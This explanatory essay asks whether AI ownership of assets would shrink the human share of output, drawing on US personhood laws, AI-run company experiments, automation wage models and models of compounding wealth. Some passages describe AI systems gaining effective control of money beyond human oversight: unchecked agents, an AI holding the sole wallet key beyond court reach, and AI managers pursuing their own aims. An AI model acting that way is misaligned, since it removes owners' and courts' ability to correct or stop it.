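# Would AI ownership of assets shrink the human share of economic output?

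## What would it mean for AI systems to own assets, and can they today?

The human share of an economy is the fraction of its total income or wealth that belongs to people, directly or through the firms, funds and states they own. Today that fraction is practically 100 percent, because machines produce a large part of the income but own none of it. A factory may belong to a company, but the company's shares ultimately belong to people, such as savers, pensioners, heirs or the citizens of a country with a state fund.

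That would change if AI systems could hold property and keep what they earn. This possibility matters most with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans do. Economists split national income into the labor share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines, patents and company stock. AGI could shrink the labor share, because employers have little reason to pay a person when an AI system can do the same work for less.

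The human share of income shrinks when some of it goes to AI-owned assets, meaning property whose legal or effective beneficiary is an AI system and not a human. A shrinking labor share does not by itself have this effect. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AGI pushes wages down to 10 and raises capital income to 90, many workers are in trouble and some owners are very rich, but humans still receive all 100. If AI systems then own a third of the capital, they collect 30 of the 90, and the human share drops to 70 percent.

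A fall in the human share is called dilution, a term from company finance. An investor who owns a tenth of a firm will own less than a tenth after the firm issues new stock to others, although the investor's stock may be worth more than before.

### A smaller share can come with more wealth

Dilution does not have to make anyone poorer. Suppose that humans own everything at the start, when total wealth is 1. For the next 30 years, human wealth grows by 15 percent a year, while the economy and total wealth both grow by 20 percent a year.

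| Year | Total wealth | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 65% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 16.4 | 43% |
| 30 | 237.4 | 66.2 | 28% |

Human wealth grows 15 percent a year and rises about 66-fold over 30 years (1.15^30 ≈ 66.2). Total wealth grows 20 percent a year and rises about 237-fold, so the human share falls to 66.2/237.4, or about 28 percent of its starting level. The share shrinks by roughly 4 percent each year (1.15/1.20 ≈ 0.96), regardless of where it starts. If humans owned 90 percent at the outset, they would finish with 25 percent.

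The growth rates are invented and far higher than any the world economy has achieved, but they show why people can disagree about whether the same future is good. Someone who cares about what humans can buy will see enormous riches in the column for human wealth, while someone who cares about who decides what the economy builds, or who can outbid whom for scarce land, will look at the last column. The 15 percent is also not guaranteed, because if people had to sell their assets to live, human wealth and the human share would both fall.

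### Three ways an AI system could come to own something

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote an instruction to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. If a merchant gave that instruction and the agent succeeded, who would own the $1 million?

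The money would most clearly belong to the agent if the agent held legal title. Banks, land registries and courts would then recognize the AI system as the owner, and it could sell the assets, lend them out or sue a thief. The merchant would have no more claim to the money than an employer has to a former employee's savings. The law would first have to treat the system as a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on recent American bills, describes legal personhood as the ability to bear rights and duties. A legal person need not be human. Corporations, for example, can own property, sign contracts and be held liable for harms, though they cannot vote.

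An AI system could also benefit from property without holding title to it. A company or trust would own the assets, and no human would effectively own the company or trust. The AI system would run it and spend the profits on whatever the system pursues, perhaps more computing power or more copies of itself. Nobody owns a charitable foundation either, but a foundation has human trustees and a purpose that a regulator can enforce, and a company of this kind might have neither.

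Under effective control, the account is in the merchant's name and the merchant pays the tax, but the agent decides where every dollar goes. This is harmless while the merchant can check the decisions, take the money out and switch the agent off. It becomes a form of AI ownership when the merchant can no longer do these things, or no longer dares to because the business would collapse without the system. The boundary is a matter of degree, and wealth statistics would not show when it had been crossed, because the million would still be counted as human wealth. Of the three forms, this is the closest to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

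A legislature can deny AI systems legal title in one sentence. To stop them from owning assets through an ownerless company, it has to change company law. Effective control is even harder to regulate, because it depends on who actually makes the decisions, and redefining "person" doesn't change that.

### The law as it stands

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own under current US law. Lawyers have yet to settle whether an AI system counts as a product, a service, a platform or something else, but the classification matters little for ownership. People and companies own or license the software, and what it earns goes to whoever owns or operates it, with contracts dividing the money where several parties are involved. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) found that no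 court had granted an AI system personhood, and notes that AI, unlike a corporation, does not independently hold or generate assets.

AI ownership faces a practical obstacle as well as a legal one, because others must be able to identify an owner before it can own anything. Hadfield and Koh point out that humans have birth registers and identity numbers, and that firms must register with a state to sue in its courts, while AI agents have no equivalent. Registration alone would not solve this, because an operator can run a thousand copies of the same model at once. A rule granting property to "the system" would have to specify whether the owner is the underlying model, one running copy, or the account through which it acts.

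Four states have gone further and passed laws denying AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in April 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Most of the early laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's bill predates ChatGPT, and AI Frontiers reports that the debate over it was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The act denies personhood to environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects as well as AI. Utah's law also covers land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases. North Dakota's sponsor did have AI in mind, and told Bloomberg Law that "AI is going to be the future" (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

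Tennessee's act is the newest and shortest. FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, says the act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. It became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, after the House passed it 93 to 2.

These laws change little at present, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers explains that they mainly constrain judges, who in a common-law system can make law through their decisions and might one day have recognized an AI system as a person. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah measures as binding on every government entity. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* found no expiry date or other clause in any of the state laws and bills that would force a legislature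 to reconsider the matter. The same article reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and that the case is pending.

Most of the bills that were pending at the start of 2026 have not become law. Legislators have introduced such measures in 12 states since 2022, and by September 2026 only the four had enacted one. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to revive some of its ideas. Wisconsin's AB 959, which would have denied AI systems any rights or responsibilities, also failed to become law. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel plans a new bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal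 liability, James (2026) reported in September in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Concern about who would own the economy has played almost no part in this legislation. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* sorts the sponsors' motives into religion, liability for harm, child safety and the reaction against rights for rivers and other natural objects, and does not mention AI systems accumulating wealth as a motive.

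### What Ohio's bill provides on property

Even so, one of the stalled bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, deals with property directly. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025. Under Section 1357.05, Ohio law would not recognize an AI system as owning, "controlling" or holding title to property, including real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. All assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are otherwise associated with it, would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. A neighboring section would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company and would void such appointments. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would have introduced nearly the same rules in Missouri.

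The attribution rule is important for the human share because it assigns every dollar an AI system earns to a recipient. But different parties often develop, deploy and operate a system, such as an AI laboratory, a software firm and a merchant, and the bill does not rank them. The bill also counts companies as persons, so the rule can assign the money to a company without requiring that any human own or control it.

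The word "controlling" also restricts less than it seems to, because the clause only denies legal recognition to AI control of property. It does not forbid an owner to let an AI system manage an account, and the attribution rule is written on the assumption that owners will. An owner who approved all of the system's proposals without reading them would not violate the property clause, though a separate section requires owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Of the three forms, the bill rules out legal title, makes an AI-run company much harder to set up, and leaves effective control largely unchanged.

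Ohio has not passed House Bill 469. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, when the technology trade group TechNet testified against the bill. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. If a bill is still in committee when the two-year session ends, it lapses and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

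### Companies without people

Under the enacted laws, an AI system is not a person. But a company is, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether a company may be run by something that is not a person. The Ohio bill tries to close this gap. The Idaho and Utah laws specifically protect the legal personhood of corporations, as Kalantry shows from the text of both statutes.

The resulting workaround uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called "members" and whose internal rules are largely set by its operating agreement. A human founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that obliges the company to carry out the decisions of a particular AI system, puts some money into the company, and resigns. The company is still a legal person with a bank account and the power to make contracts, but it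 has no owner, so nobody has a right to its profits. The AI system directs the company, which holds the property, but the system itself legally owns nothing.

It is doubtful that this would hold up. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for some months, so the founder would need another workaround, such as making two companies each other's only member, and a court might well reject it. The case in favor rests mainly on the absence of a prohibition. A 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by John Nay, found no clear bar in several states' laws to an AI agent running a company with no human in charge, but that does not establish that the law permits it.

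In an article for *Fortune*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) now propose a statute to create a new kind of Delaware entity, the artificial intelligence company or AIC. Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so the article gives the promoters' case. An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily affairs. At the agent's direction, the company could sue, be sued, and hold and dispose of property, at first inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with its own rules. The bill will probably reach Delaware's legislature in 2027.

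An AIC would still have owners, however, who would receive its profits, and one purpose of the plan is to protect them from liability for what the agent does. The plan would therefore give an AI system a great deal of control over property but leave the benefit with humans, at least for as long as they can tell what the agent is doing and stop it. The plan would be a much larger step if an AIC could own itself or belong to another AIC.

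### Tests so far

A few businesses tested the limits of these rules in 2026. The most talked-about case is Manfred, an AI agent from ClawBank, a project of the developer Justice Conder. On May 1, Conder announced that Manfred had legally formed its own company and had an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to TradeBytes (2026), Manfred was the first AI agent to form a company on its own. ClawBank's long-term aim is a "zero-human company" that would run day to day without people.

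All of this rests on the developer's word, repeated by small cryptocurrency news outlets. Claw Times mentions that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes the company as an LLC with the software as its single controller, and notes that it is still unclear who the "responsible party" is on Form SS-4, the application for a federal tax number. Manfred also runs on someone else's computers, so a human can shut it down. Under ordinary property law, that person, the human who signed the papers, or a company one of them owns is the likely owner of whatever Manfred earns.

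A bank has to verify who its customer is, but a cryptocurrency wallet is controlled by a secret key, and whoever has the key can move the money without giving a name. An AI system that held the only copy of a key would have effective control of the coins without any legal title to them, and a court that ordered their return might have nobody to compel. Such a wallet could work even in Idaho or Tennessee, since the personhood laws there do not affect it. The reports on Manfred do not establish that it holds the only copy of its key. According to Claw Times, Conder said that Manfred could trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies and convert them to dollars and back, which shows that it has access to the money but does not show whether a human has access too.

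The Miami Herald reports that since April 2026 a platform from Meow, a San Francisco startup, has let an AI agent form a company, obtain a tax number, open a business account, issue cards and send payments, all from one typed instruction. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) advertises this in terms that sound like AI ownership, saying that every agent can run its own LLC and every LLC can have its own account and card.

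Meow's own help pages describe a more ordinary arrangement, in which the agent works like a clerk with a company card. Banks must identify and verify anyone who owns or controls a quarter or more of a company that opens an account, according to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. An LLC with a single member is by default disregarded for federal income tax, so its income appears on the member's personal return. According to *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Meow's guide to setting up the company and account through Anthropic's AI model Claude, the agent cannot send payments until someone enables them, and the account holder can revoke its authority with one click. The agent's role would be different only if the human owner never looked at the account.

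Neither case has produced an AI-owned asset in the strict sense, but both show that few barriers now keep an AI agent from handling money day to day. The remaining barriers are banks' identity checks and the need for a human name on the company's papers, and neither was designed with the human share of economic output in mind.

### Proposals to change the law

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. Hadfield and Koh set out two options without choosing between them. One is to register every contract-making agent to a human or company that answers for its actions. The other is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, which would require them to own assets that a court could seize. Delaware's proposed AIC would put a supervised agent in charge of a company's property.

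By contrast, bills like those in Ohio and Missouri would bar AI systems from owning any property. AI Frontiers opposes such blanket bans as premature. It suggests narrower bans, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, along with small trials of limited legal status for AI systems.

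## What income is left to humans if their labor loses its value?

Most people live on income from work rather than from assets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department data for the whole economy and reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income.

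These figures are low, but an economy in which human work earns almost nothing is still hypothetical. The Bureau found that hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2 percent over the year and real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. Output per hour rose faster, by 2.4 percent, which is how the labor share can fall while pay goes up.

If wages were negligible, people could live on dividends, rents, government payments or charity. But the government and donors would need income too, and nearly all income would come from assets. Welfare payments would depend on who owned the machines, land and firms, and on how much of the owners' income the state could tax, so it matters whether AI systems could own some of those assets.

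### Why more machines have so far meant higher wages

Two centuries of building machines have not driven wages down. The usual explanation is that machines and workers complement each other. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers as an example. When there are too few hands to swing the hammers, the hammers lose value and the hands gain value.

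The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms shift toward machines when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. If σ is below 1, accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and labor and capital are called gross complements. If σ is above 1, accumulating capital raises that share, and they are called gross substitutes.

Suppose a workshop produces goods worth 100, of which its workers and the owners of its machines receive 50 each. The number of workers stays the same while the owners add machines. Competition pays each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output. The standard formula is Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), where K is machines and L is workers, and it gives these results:

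| Relation of machines to workers | Machines | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1× | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Gross complements (σ = 0.5) | 4× | 160 | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| | 16× | 188 | 177 | 11 | 94% |
| Gross substitutes (σ = 2) | 4× | 225 | 75 | 150 | 33% |
| | 16× | 625 | 125 | 500 | 20% |
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 4× | 250 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
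| | 16× | 850 | 50 | 800 | 6% |

If machines and workers are complements, owners who build 16 times as many machines end up with less income than they started with, because each machine is nearly useless without more people to run it. If the two are gross substitutes, owners gain more than workers, but wages still rise. Workers gain nothing only if the two are perfect substitutes, because an extra machine is then equivalent to an extra worker and does not make the existing workers more productive.

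The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that labor and capital had long been gross substitutes, so that the accumulation of capital by the rich would keep widening inequality. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labor. They also point out that capital's share in developed countries has fluctuated between 20 and 40 percent without a lasting rise. Inventors, they add, have mainly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the bottleneck. But they expect Piketty to be right about the future, because machines that can do all human work would remove that bottleneck.

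### When wages rise and when they collapse

Automation arrives one task at a time, though the example treats work as a single thing. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small, unchanging tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading the expression on a student's face. The tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. They vary in complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need to do them. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially over time.

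Labor stays scarce, and wages stay above what a machine earns, as long as there is enough capital to cover the tasks that machines can do. In the model, this requires the ratio of capital to labor, K/L, to exceed Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks machines can do. That threshold is one when machines can do half of all tasks and nine when they can do 90 percent. If capital falls short, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them take work that a machine could do, and competition brings everyone's wage down to the machine's level. Labor and capital are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even though the tasks are still complements.

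Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, an economy has ten times as much capital as labor. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent. Wages in this example rise fastest shortly before they collapse, so rising wages are poor evidence that automation is safe for workers.

What happens in the long run depends first on whether human tasks run out. Korinek and Suh consider an unbounded distribution of complexity, in which some tasks always remain beyond the machines, and a bounded one, in which they do not. The argument for a bound is that the human brain has finite computing power. New occupations do not refute it, because on this view they recombine old tasks. "Prompt engineering", for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging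 it, all of which people did long before generative AI. The simulations cover four cases:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human-only tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
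| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh took the figures of 5 and 20 years from a guess about the arrival of AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The size of the wage collapse comes from their model. With the parameters used in the simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. It then stays at 0.5 while output growth settles at 18 percent a year, so labor's share of output falls toward zero.

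### The race between automation and capital

Wages can stagnate even if there are always some tasks that only humans can do. Korinek and Suh show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human-only tasks each year, wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With their parameters, capital can grow by up to 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over no more than 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow as fast as output and labor keeps a stable share of it. If they take over more than 18 percent a year, capital grows too slowly to keep up, and wages stagnate at the cost of having a machine do the same work.

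Between those rates, workers grow richer, but their share of income falls toward zero and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. If machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 12 percent a year but output grows by 18 percent. The paper gives the long-run labor share in this range as one, which must be a slip for zero, since wages that always grow more slowly than output cannot end up as the whole of it.

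Workers in this model suffer from too little capital, not too much, because machines have to be built before they can take over the tasks open to them, and until then people compete for that work at the machine's rate. Saving therefore helps workers, and the 18 percent figure depends on people saving about 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, capital would grow by only 2.5 percent a year under the same formulas, and wages would stagnate once machines took over more than 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks annually. The business-as-usual scenario, at 1 percent, would still be below that limit, but by a much smaller margin.

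Scarce natural resources make the outlook for labor worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource such as land or minerals earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even under business as usual. But AI that speeds up research would raise the returns to everything, including labor. A society could also keep labor scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up a growing fraction of output.

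The pace of automation is an input to the model, but real firms choose what to automate. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Lydia Nottingham initially hoped that people could keep inventing more complex tasks for themselves. But the better paid people are for the tasks they still do, the more a firm can earn by automating those tasks, a point Nottingham credits to Trammell.

### Would the remaining wage cover the cost of living?

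The research group Epoch AI has published an argument that a wage at the machine's level would eventually stop being a decent wage, even if machines are very productive. Wages tend to equal what one more worker adds to output, and AGI would in effect add a huge number of workers. If factories, railroads and power lines grow more slowly than the number of AI systems, each worker has less to work with and adds less. Better technology could outweigh this effect for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives, and wages could even rise.

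But technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy limit output, and adding more AI workers pushes wages down. In a purely human economy, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because the workforce would shrink. AI workers don't eat, so wages could stay below that level. The article's author guesses, without using a model, that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

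Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least inferior to machines. That is true, but it guarantees only that a job exists, not that it pays any particular wage. If an AI system could do the same work for a dollar a day, nobody would have to pay a person more than that unless they preferred a human.

### Does the labor share have to reach zero?

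In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could raise capital's share, even to 70 percent, but objects that reaching 100 percent requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people have a comparative advantage, or capital must grow without limit relative to labor.

Capital will grow without limit only if building one more machine is worthwhile however many there already are. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year in return for putting off spending, and the machine must also earn back the value it loses. Fast progress hinders accumulation because it makes last year's hardware obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI equipment could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. For capital to keep growing, each new machine would then have to return about 33 percent a year. If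 the return fell below that, accumulation would stop and labor would keep some share of income, perhaps 20 or 30 percent.

That is a demanding condition, but AI might meet it. Korinek and Suh assume that under full automation capital yields 50 percent a year, against a hurdle of 14 percent. If their machines lost 30 percent of their value a year instead of 10, the hurdle would rise to 34 percent and long-run growth would slow from 18 percent to 8 percent. But the 50 percent yield is also an assumption. Albrecht's argument about land is stronger. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, capital does stop growing and labor keeps a share above zero, but wages still fall to the machine's level.

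The requirement that machines be perfect substitutes for labor is weaker than it looks. Trammell and Patel say that full automation, as they define it, does not require machines to take over every job. Athletes and artists could go on performing, as long as the public sees machine-made entertainment as a reasonable alternative and doesn't spend a growing share of its income on human performances. Wages might even be very high in absolute terms. Korinek and Suh reach a labor share of zero even with tasks that complement one another. Perfect substitution is also not enough on its own to reduce labor's share, although Albrecht treats it as if it were. In the workshop example, labor's income stayed at 50 throughout, and its share fell only because the number of machines grew.

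Albrecht's objection therefore counts much more against the claim that labor's share would fall to zero than against the claim that income would shift from wages to assets. Even in Albrecht's milder scenario, in which capital's share levels off at 70 or 80 percent, most of the income people could claim would depend on owning assets.

### Who owns the assets now

If people owned all the capital and AI systems owned none, the human share would be 100 percent, but many people could still have almost nothing. Trammell and Patel describe current American inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

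If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers. Much of its value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes. The land under it may be worth little. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

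Company stock stands to gain far more from automation, but 42 percent of Americans held none in 2022. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. The bottom half owned 1 percent. Ownership of young AI firms that have not yet gone public is even more concentrated.

Suppose all income went to American households in proportion to the public stock they held in 2023. The average household in the bottom half would receive a fiftieth of the mean income, and the average household in the top 1 percent would receive 54 times the mean. The economy would have to grow fifty-fold before the poorer household reached today's mean income, which would take nearly 24 years even at 18 percent a year. This calculation is not a forecast, because it leaves out homes, private firms and government payments,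 but it shows how large a gap government payments would have to fill.

The same problem exists between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of underused labor and could import the equipment to make it productive. If machines replace labor, that advantage disappears, and a country's income per person will roughly reflect the capital it started with. Natural resources would not make up the difference soon, because they earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

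Most people without assets also rely on wages to acquire them. They save from their pay while they are young and live on the savings when they are old. If wages collapsed, people who owned nothing could get assets only by inheriting them or receiving them from someone else, most likely the state.

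## How would AI-held capital compound against human-held capital?

When nearly all income comes from assets, the human share depends on whether human wealth grows as fast as AI-held wealth. Call the two amounts H and A. If A grows at a constant rate a, and H at a constant rate h, then after t years

A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^((a−h)t)

and the human share is 1/(1 + A/H). Only the gap between the two rates matters. With continuously compounded rates, a gap of 2 percentage points changes the shares just as fast in an economy that grows by 40 percent a year as in one that grows by 4 percent.

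Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth and people own the other 99 percent. If AI wealth (A) grows at a continuous annual rate a, and human wealth (H) grows at a slower rate h, AI systems will own half of all wealth once the ratio A/H has grown 99-fold. That takes ln(99)/(a−h) years, or about 4.6 divided by the difference between the two growth rates.

| AI growth advantage | AI share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until AI systems own half |
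|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | Never |
| 2 points | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 230 |
| 5 points | 3.4% | 11% | 60% | 92 |
| 10 points | 11% | 60% | Over 99% | 46 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If AI systems began with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would reach half 115 years later with a 2-point advantage, but only 23 years later with a 10-point advantage. If they began with nothing, they would need to get a first holding before it could compound. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* suggests pay as one source, since an AI system that uses real resources has to be paid, and under some property rules AI systems could save that pay and eventually control most capital.

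Returns fluctuate in practice, but the formula can be adapted to allow for this. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, derive a version for two investors with random returns, in which the gap is the average difference between the logarithms of their returns. Population geneticists use similar equations to track competing variants of a gene.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a gap could last for a century or more, because few fortunes have outgrown the economy for that long.

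### Christiano's model

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014), offers a model of how shares of wealth change over time and a reason to think that AI could alter the pattern. In the model, whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Some owners spend part of what they have and others reinvest everything, so the spenders' share shrinks until patient owners hold almost all the wealth. The distribution then stays fixed, and someone who received 1 percent of the world's resources could keep 1 percent for a very long time.

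Christiano calls the model "empirically untenable" as a description of the present. Most of its failures come from the fact that people are the most important resource in today's economy, and owning capital now does not give anyone control over the people of the next generation. Christiano lists four such failures and argues that AI could reverse each of them:

| Why the model fails today | What AI could change |
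|---|---|
| Later generations do not reliably share the values of earlier ones. | Owners could probably, in time, determine the values of new AI systems directly. |
| Someone with 1 percent of capital gets only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to wages. | Someone with 1 percent of resources would also own about 1 percent of the AI workforce and receive what it earns. |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. | AI systems might gain political representation, and those that shared an owner's values would protect that owner's influence. |
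| Owners die, and their successors have somewhat different aims. | An AI manager could share the owner's aims exactly and run indefinitely, or be copied. |

The second reversal is the most secure, since it follows from full automation. The first and last depend on developers being able to give AI systems the values they intend. If developers cannot do that, an owner who hands a fortune to an AI manager may lose it because the manager pursues its own aims. The third looks weakest at present, because state laws oppose AI personhood and voters might find it easy to tax AI owners, who cannot vote.

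Christiano's model groups wealth by the values it serves instead of by who holds it, so an AI system that faithfully invests for a human adds to the human share. The model therefore gives AI systems no advantage over a patient person with a loyal AI manager. The starting shares are very important, because they may last. Christiano found it plausible, "though very far from certain", that the distribution of influence would become fixed in this way, and worried most that much of that influence might first pass to machines with alien values.

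### Who saves more

Wealth grows by its return minus what its owner spends. People spend on food, housing, children and retirement, and their estates are often divided or used up after they die. An AI owner would have no household to support and need not die. It would still have to pay for its computing, which could leave it with little or nothing to save.

Suppose AI systems and people earn the same return on capital, but AI systems reinvest all of their returns while people spend 40 percent of theirs. At a 5 percent return, human wealth grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than AI wealth, and AI systems that start with 1 percent of all capital own half after 230 years. At a 25 percent return, the gap is 10 points a year, and AI systems own half after 46 years. If people instead spent a fixed 2 percent of their wealth each year, the gap would be 2 points at any return, so higher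 returns would not speed up the shift.

In an economy that still relied on wages, workers' savings would pay for part of the new capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy (2026)* models how, as capital and artificial labor accumulate, the savings from their income can grow large enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. After that, whoever received and saved the machine income would own most of the new capital.

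AI owners would not necessarily save everything they earned. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that if AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption. An AI system that spent its profits on proving theorems for their own sake would accumulate wealth more slowly than a thriftier owner, just as a person who bought yachts would. But if many AI systems owned property, the thriftiest would gradually come to hold most of the AI-owned wealth. That wealth would then be in more patient hands on average, even if no individual system changed.

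### Why the most patient saver ends up with the capital

Economists have a stricter version of this argument, which goes back to a conjecture by Frank Ramsey in 1928. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) considers households that differ in patience and cannot borrow against their future wages. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Impatient households stop saving once the return is too low to make waiting worthwhile, and start spending what they have. The most patient household keeps saving until it owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

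The wages make this outcome bearable, and full automation could take them away. The outcome also does not require endless growth, so the limits to accumulation that Albrecht describes might hold down total wealth without protecting the human share, because patient owners could keep buying assets from impatient ones.

A discount factor, β, measures patience. Someone with a β of 0.97 gives a benefit next year 97 percent of the weight of the same benefit now. In the simplest standard model, with logarithmic utility and no wages, that person spends 3 percent of their wealth each year, while an owner with a β of 0.99 spends 1 percent. The more patient owner's wealth therefore grows by about 2 percent a year relative to the other's, whatever return they both earn. If the more patient owners were AI systems that began with 1 percent of wealth, they would own half after about 225 years.

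Later work also considered the accuracy of beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines which traders "survive", meaning that their consumption does not dwindle to nothing. When markets are complete, so that people can trade claims on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. In the simplest case, with independent random events, each trader has a score, ln β − D, where β is the trader's discount factor and D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Only traders with the highest score survive in the long run.

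The score puts patience and accuracy on the same scale. Suppose the economy depends on the toss of a fair coin each year. A trader who thinks heads has a 60 percent chance has a D of about 0.02. That error sets the trader back as much each year as having a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.99.

These results rest on strong assumptions. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes an economy in which a fixed set of traders live forever and bet on the future in complete markets. An AI owner would resemble these traders more than any person does, but real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley found that incomplete markets can fail to select for accurate traders.

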